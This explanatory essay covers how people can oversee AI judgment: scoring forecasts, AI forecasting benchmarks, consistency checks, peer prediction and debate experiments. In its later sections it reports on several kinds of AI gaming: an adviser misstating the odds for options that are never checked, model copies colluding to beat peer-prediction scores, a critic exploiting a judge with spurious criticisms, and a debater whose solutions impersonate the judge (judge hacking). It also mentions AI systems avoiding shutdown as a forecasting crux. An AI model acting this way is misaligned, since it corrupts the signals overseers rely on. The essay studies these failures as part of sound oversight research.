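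Disagreement between experts doesn't show whether anyone has made a mistake. Two surgeons might disagree about whether an operation is "worth it" for a patient because one misread the scan, because the scan is ambiguous, or because one cares more about avoiding a second operation. Averaging their judgments helps when one misread the scan, but when they differ in what they care about, it yields a compromise that may suit neither the patient nor either surgeon.

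Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by collecting more than one verdict from each person. A McKinsey Quarterly interview about *Noise* notes that people often give different answers when they see the same problem twice without recognising it. Such contradictions probably reflect inconsistency rather than a stable difference in values. Researchers can also let experts exchange reasons and see whether the disagreement shrinks. The football analysts' opinions did converge after discussion, although social pressure may have contributed as well as good arguments. Researchers can also record the experts' reasons. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists explained their judgments of 50 cancer cases in writing, and the researchers kept the disagreements as data instead of forcing a consensus.

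Consensus among experts can even do harm. Cortes and Lawrence argue that since reviewers will make some errors, it may be better for those errors to vary, so that the same type of paper doesn't lose out every time. Developers who train an AI system on one agreed set of expert judgments lose this variation, and the system repeats the experts' shared mistakes for every user.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

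Since agreement is limited evidence, it helps to know when experts are likely to be right. Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgment for much of his career, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they asked why their impressions of experts were so different, and found that they mostly agreed.

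Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Fireground command often does too, because buildings burn in fairly regular ways and commanders soon see whether they were right. Picking individual stocks and making long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, so decades of experience add little. Forecasters' wide disagreement about the risks of AI partly reflects this lack of regularity. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, because people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions hold.

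Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the psychologist Robin Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician known for recognising typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably infecting them, and every new case made his diagnoses look correct. Knee surgeons had a milder version of the problem, since their patients' recoveries seemed to confirm that the operation worked.

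Experts can also meet the conditions for one part of their job but not another. A surgeon learns quickly whether she has closed a wound well, but may never learn whether a patient she turned away would have benefited from an operation. Reviewers at NeurIPS seldom find out whether they were right to reject a paper. The physicians who graded HealthBench responses presumably had good clinical instincts about some of the cases, but no patient acted on the advice, so they could not learn from outcomes which of their grades were wrong.

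## Forecasting as judgment that can be scored later

Forecasters can usually find out how well they did by waiting, unlike the physicians who graded HealthBench responses. When an AI system gives a patient a 70% chance of less pain in a year, there is no reference answer until the year is over. An overseer can then score the forecast without knowing medicine or being better at forecasting than the system. Forecasts are therefore a good test of how far people can oversee judgment by waiting for results.

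### Scoring a probability

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good, because events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for grading many forecasts together. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

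Suppose an event really has a 0.7 chance of happening. A forecaster who reports *p* can expect a score of

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = 0.21 + (p - 0.7)^2$$

Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25. Any other report also does worse than the honest one, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Some natural alternatives are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*. The forecaster would then do best by reporting 1, with an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 0.7. A developer who trained a model on that rule would be teaching it to overstate its confidence.

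Forecasting skill includes both calibration and discrimination. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A forecaster with good discrimination gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show why calibration isn't enough in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, using an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope. Exactly one does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so the outcomes given a 10% chance happen 20% of the time. The second forecaster is therefore less well calibrated than the first, even though their forecasts are more informative.

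The Brier score takes account of both qualities. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts by grouping together the forecasts that give the same probability:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

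Here *n*ₖ is the number of forecasts in group *k*, *p*ₖ is the probability they gave, *o*ₖ is the share of those events that happened, and *ō* is the share of events that happened over all *N* forecasts. The first forecaster scores 0.0099, all of it from the uncertainty term. For the second, miscalibration adds about 0.0005 to that and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, giving a better (lower) score of about 0.0085.

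An average Brier score can still hide how well a forecaster does on the questions that matter most. Paleka and Goel's group imagine a test in which half of the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.10. An overseer worried about rare, serious harms from AI advice would have to score forecasts of those harms separately.

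### Political experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts because he noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts gave quite different accounts of how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the forecasts were about whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same.

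The experts barely did better than someone who gave all three options equal chances, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly so happened. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Tetlock called the two types hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs were popular with the media, so an audience choosing experts by how convincing they sounded would often have picked the less accurate ones.

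A later tournament, run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, produced more encouraging results. Teams forecast world events, mostly less than a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won easily. After each year it put the best 2% or so into teams of "superforecasters". They stayed well ahead the next year, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky.

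Forecasting skill exists, and organisers could identify skilled forecasters by scoring their predictions, without first agreeing on who the experts were. This puts Goldman's argument for track records into practice, but it took several years and hundreds of questions with clear answers.

### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asks AI systems questions about the future and scores their answers as events unfold. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, and it seems to have done so slightly early. The institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*,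 found that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, which suit a system that can look up many numbers. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so newer AI systems are being compared with a fixed baseline. The company sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the difference in dates grows less reliable with time. In April, Good Judgment's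 *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) also pointed out that superforecasters had a commanding lead on market questions, but by July Cassi's system had passed them on those questions too.

However, a high score on market questions may not take much judgment. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August and found that 442 did worse than the price they were shown. None beat it by more than luck could explain among that many forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the price will get similar scores even if one is better at thinking about the future.

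Live contests on the forecasting site Metaculus provide a more recent comparison with people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a lead well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Combining all 274 bots gave much worse results than combining the best ten, so anyone assembling a panel of AI advisers needs a record of their scores to know which to leave out. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make these agents.

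In these results, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within months. People established this without being able to check the reasoning behind each forecast, and the same scoring would work just as well for a system better than any human.

### Testing on events that have already happened

Forecasts can take months to score, so developers often test a model on past events and try to limit it to information from before those events. Paleka and Goel's group describe several ways in which the answers can still leak. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher collecting questions with known answers in 2025 could include this one, because she died in 2022. But a "yes" could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows the test took place in 2025 can infer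 that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% had in another.

Search engines also leak answers, because their ranking of old pages reflects what people learned later. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff is not completely reliable either, so the researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after it. They also recommend using only past questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

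Even a test on real future events can reward the wrong behaviour if only the winner matters. Many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the American election of 2024. If 100 questions all depended on one evenly matched election, an honest forecaster would answer 50% to each and score 0.25. A gambler who assumed one result would score either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is much worse. But with enough gamblers in the contest, one of them will probably come first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said that he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Developers who test many models and release the one at the top of the leaderboard could pick an overconfident model in the same way, even with a strictly proper score.

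### Scoring research judgment by its results

Outcomes can be used to grade more than probabilities. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses them to measure the skill researchers call taste, or at least the part of it that consists of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It contains eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The AI system being tested describes each experiment to a separate agent, which does all the coding and runs the experiment. The system then reads the agent's report and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one powerful chip. Its final submission is scored on data it has never seen.

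The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and an AI system needed 20, the system was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient across the problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

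TasteVal did not require anyone to decide whether a particular experiment was a good idea. This is a large advantage over the usual approach, which Anthropic used in a similarly named test, TASTE. There, AI safety researchers compared 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model's score depends on how often it shares their preferences. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers about 77% of the time. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks in TASTE whenever it correctly disagreed with them, whereas it would gain marks in TasteVal.

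TasteVal depends on problems with quick, clear scores, which are rare in research. A separate experiment hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, had to work out for itself whether it was making progress. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also still had access to the scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who didn't.

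A model could also get good results despite poor scientific habits. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment. An overseer who looked only at final scores would not have noticed this, and it could do more damage in a field where a mistaken conclusion doesn't show up in a score the same day.

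### What an outcome leaves unsettled

A correct forecast can come with a wrong explanation, as the knee example showed. If one surgeon gives the patient a 70% chance of improving because trimming the meniscus will remove the source of her pain, and another gives her 70% because knee pain like hers usually eases, her improvement isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Outcomes can distinguish between two explanations only when the explanations lead to different forecasts, and researchers needed the sham operation to create such a case.

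A failed forecast doesn't necessarily refute the explanation either. When Tetlock asked experts about their failed predictions, many kept their theories and said that they had almost been right, that their timing was slightly off, or that an unforeseeable event had intervened. Some of these excuses may have been true, but the experts were much less inclined to attribute their successes to luck.

People also act on advice, so only the forecast for the option they choose can be checked against an outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that advises courts on bail. If it predicts that a suspect will reoffend and the judge keeps him in jail, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

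This also gives an adviser room to cheat. An AI system whose score depends on the accuracy of its forecasts could tell the patient, correctly, that she has a 70% chance of improving with surgery and, falsely, that she has a 10% chance without it. She chooses surgery, and the system gets a good score for the first forecast and no penalty for the second. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out what it would take to prevent this. The person deciding has to choose at random, giving each option some chance, and divide the adviser's score by the probability of the option that came up. If option *a* has probability π and the forecast about it would earn a score *S*, the expected contribution is

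$$\pi \times \frac{S}{\pi} = S$$

The adviser then has as much reason to be honest about the unlikely option as about the likely one. But the person deciding must be willing to take the worse option occasionally. A patient could reasonably refuse even a one-in-a-hundred chance of this, although patients who join a randomised trial accept something similar.

A forecast of the form "if A happens, then B" is also easy to mistake for a claim about what A would cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do, and gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even a well-calibrated forecast might link the two because a weak economy makes both more likely, and it would then mislead a voter who took it as advice.

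Some outcomes are also too few or come too late to be useful for scoring. If a system forecasts 70% when the true rate is 60%, it takes about 100 resolved forecasts of the same kind before the error can be clearly distinguished from luck. A weather service collects that many in a few months, but a person deciding whether to change careers never will, so she has to assume that the system's record on other people's questions applies to hers.

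### Disagreement about AI risk

Forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity this century are extremely hard to score, because they concern a single, distant event that in the worst case would leave nobody alive to check them. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on this risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Long discussions hardly moved either group. By the end, the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

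The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap, or 5%. Part of the reason is that each side could accept either answer without changing its view much. A sceptic may fully expect AI systems to acquire that ability and still think that people would stop them from doing much harm with it.

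The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to have been about how soon things would happen and how well societies would adapt. Later evidence will bear on both questions, but perhaps too slowly to help anyone who has to decide what to do in the meantime.

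Track records haven't shown which side has better judgment either. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and experts in relevant fields at 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had been too cautious, the superforecasters more so. But the scores cover only short-range questions that have resolved, and the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on those and their views on the long-range risk of extinction.

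### Checking whether forecasts agree with one another

When no outcome is available, an overseer can still check whether a system contradicts itself. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the overseer can't tell which from this check alone.

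Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. A human can't tell whether its assessment of a difficult position is right. But in positions without pawns or castling, turning the board around makes no difference to the game, so its assessment should stay the same. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the assessment changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the 200,000 positions they tested, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In the most striking examples, turning or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A beginner could see that at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

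For forecasts, the rules come from probability theory. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured violations of ten rules by the profit that a clever gambler could make from them. If a forecaster gives one candidate a 50% chance of winning and gives everyone else together 60%, a gambler can bet against both numbers and gain whoever wins. The most informative rule they tested concerns conditional probabilities:

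$$P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

On questions from forecasting sites, the models that broke this rule least also tended to have the best Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. Other rules were far less useful for predicting Brier scores. On questions written from news articles, models that gave more consistent answers to a question and its opposite had slightly worse Brier scores. The study covered only a few models, and the correlation may arise because better models are better at everything.

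A system can pass some of these checks with uninformative answers. If it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for a question and its opposite always add up to 100%, although it fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Training a system to pass every check would not ensure accuracy, since a mistaken theory can be perfectly consistent. The researchers built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove a chosen kind of contradiction, and it became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

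More capable forecasters still give logically inconsistent answers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied one that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search. When they asked a language model to reconcile the forecaster's conflicting answers, the revisions removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. They then trained a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a set of related questions and revise the answers together. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

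The reasoning evidently contained useful information that the probabilities did not. The result suggests that contradictions are a good sign of where a forecaster needs to think again. It doesn't show that consistency can replace outcomes, because the training also used the real outcomes of past questions.

### Scoring people against one another

Other substitutes score people against one another's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone believes the other group is skilled and trying hard, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the truth. On questions whose outcomes became known, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid according to the outcomes. The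 researchers then used the method to estimate how many deaths various Covid-19 policies would prevent, which nobody could observe directly.

Scoring forecasters by how close they come to another group's median doesn't reward them for knowing better than that group. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think that a policy has a 40% chance of working, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 40% and none for reporting 10%. If the other surgeons all believed in trimming a torn meniscus, a surgeon who had noticed the problem with it would have scored best by leaving it out of her forecast. Two copies of one AI model could get perfect scores by giving the same answer, without considering the question.

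Peer prediction tries to reward private knowledge instead of conformity. In the version that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described in 2005, the organiser scores a person's report by how well it helps to predict what somebody else will report. That requires the organiser to know in advance how people's opinions tend to be related. Drazen Prelec had removed this requirement a year earlier in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), by asking everyone for their own answer and also for a prediction of how other people would answer. Someone who gives answer *k* receives

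$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄* is the share of people who gave a particular answer, *ȳ* is the geometric average of the shares people predicted for it, and *y* is this person's own prediction. The first term rewards giving an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second rewards predicting other people's answers accurately.

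For example, a clinic might ask former patients whether they regret an operation. Suppose 30% say yes, but the average prediction was 20%. Each person who said yes gets ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, from the first term, and each person who said no gets ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. A patient who regrets the operation will think regret is more common than patients without regrets do, so she should expect her honest answer to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, and the group is large and starts from shared assumptions, nobody can do better by lying.

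The method can be applied to questions that have no outcome to wait for, including some about values, and a variant of it can correct a majority. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed in 2017 that when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people will get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than people predict on average, and the researchers' rule therefore selects it. This works when the people who are right understand the common mistake. It would not have helped with the aether, because no informed minority of physicists expected the others to be wrong.

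The truth serum also depends on people not coordinating. Prelec's scores add up to zero across the group whatever anyone answers, so a group whose members all give the same answer, and predict this, gets the same average score as an honest group. Strangers would find this hard to arrange, but copies of one AI model might do it without coordinating, since they would tend to give the same answer and each could predict the others' answers from its own.

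## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

People often have to act on advice before anyone can measure its outcome, so they need a way to judge the argument itself. Debate is meant to help, but the theorems about it assume a judge who gets the last step right. Since 2022, researchers have tested debate with real judges, both people and AI models. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. In most of these experiments, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time.

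### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The early experiments mostly used questions about short stories. Julian Michael, who led one of them, explained the design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. Each debater defends one of two answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations from it.

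Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that one or two rounds of argument between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael's group got better results with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that debaters optimised for persuasiveness helped them more. Human judges in that study were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, according to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

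When the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, the judge mostly has to compare answers with quotations. Suppose the question is why a character left home. One debater says she was afraid and quotes a line in which she bolts the door every night. The other says she was bored but can't find a line that fits as well. From the quotation, the judge learns something that only a reader of the story could have known. Comparing an answer with a quotation is close to checking a recall claim, although some of the questions need interpretation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gains come from finding evidence rather than from verifying answers better.

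Many real questions do involve hidden text. An AI system may have read thousands of pages of medical notes or contracts that its user never will, and a debate could point the user to the important page. But when two surgeons have studied the same scan and disagree about what it means, there is no hidden text for either to quote.

It is also unclear how much the debaters' responses to each other help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge was nearly as accurate as after a debate. Either the debaters were failing to refute each other, or the judge wasn't benefiting from their refutations. The original case for debate relies on refutation, but these results could mostly reflect the benefit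 of hearing both sides.

### People as judges

Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would still help people who had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could put questions to either of them. (The researchers also had debates about climate change, but only AI models judged those.)

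People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who gained about seven percentage points from debates and lost about seven from consultancy. Sceptics improved under both procedures, and the 4.7-point gap between their final scores under the two could be due to chance.

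Consultancy did badly because the consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Having an opponent seems to have prevented many of these mistakes. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancy sessions.

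Judges were overconfident under both procedures, but less so after debates. If their stated confidence is treated as a probability, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

This is good evidence that an opposing voice protects people from a persuasive adviser who is wrong. It is less clear that an opposing voice helps with judgment, because GPT-4o had reference documents the judges lacked. The debates may have worked partly by showing people the relevant evidence, as the debates about hidden stories did.

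Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such documents. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic airliners, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. For example, one pair was about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research into them. A participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. They collected 507 decisions in total, each from a different person.

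Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the contrast between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point gap in final accuracy or to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The evidence is firmer that people who read a debate switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

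Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their results don't support this. They had another group read a debate about one question and then answer a different question on the same topic, to see whether their general understanding had improved. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the later figure was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The researchers point out that this group ended up about as accurate as the people who answered the question they had read about. The uncertainty in that comparison ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is weak evidence that the gains carry over. A larger study might still find that they do.

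The best results came from combining judges. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These figures come from regrouping answers the study had already collected, so they are not a separate test. But weighting plausibly helped, since 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. Discussion among judges after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

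### AI models as judges

Training a model can require a huge number of verdicts, so developers would like an AI model to act as the judge. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge their debates, with the following results.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
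| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were clearly more than chance. Most of the larger models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be talked out of correct answers. To make the test harder, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic airliner. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions also told judges to change their minds if given strong enough reasons, so these results may partly measure how a model handles conflicting orders.

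Discussion did not reliably help AI judges either. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, making the judges reach a consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave up correct answers somewhat more often than incorrect ones. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. However, the researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so the benefit may not have come from mixing the models.

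Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results from AI judges. GPT-4o judged Covid-19 debates about as well as people did, and its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of their human participants. These debaters also had documents to cite.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed record. In their version of debate, a proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. Correct and incorrect solutions count equally towards the judge's score, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

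The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model debating and a weaker one judging. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs, although one of those gains fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. It made no difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critique instead of checking it. One of those judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers examined. That fell to 16–31% when a critic took part.

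Five pairs are not many, and the successful judges were also more capable in general. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same researchers, added maths problems and described the split as a minimum level of ability the judge has to reach. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed hardly any verdicts. This fits Arnesen's finding about separate consultants, and suggests that a single critique might give most of the benefit of a whole debate.

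Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic is better than the judge before using debate. This is sensible advice for code, since a developer can run the programs and count how often each model was right. But nobody has a set of correct answers for questions such as whether an operation is worth it for a particular patient, so the two models can't be compared this way.

### Training on debates

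Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but researchers have only recently started using it to train capable ones. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to win did not make the judge more accurate, as one would expect if a consultant gets better at defending right and wrong answers alike.

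Two projects in 2026 trained debaters on maths with a weaker AI model as the judge and reached rather different conclusions. In the one by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. The other, by a Google DeepMind team, used harder problems and a stronger model. Its paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, attributes part of the difference in conclusions to how easy Wells's problems were for the model at the start of training.

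In DeepMind's set-up, one model writes a solution as Alice and criticises it as Bob. The judge is a weaker model that stays the same throughout training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The team also trained a copy of the model without Bob, on the judge's votes alone. The problems had known answers, so the team could track accuracy without using it in training.

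Without Bob, accuracy peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising. Alice had learned judge hacking, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. So debate closed about 45% of the gap:

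$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

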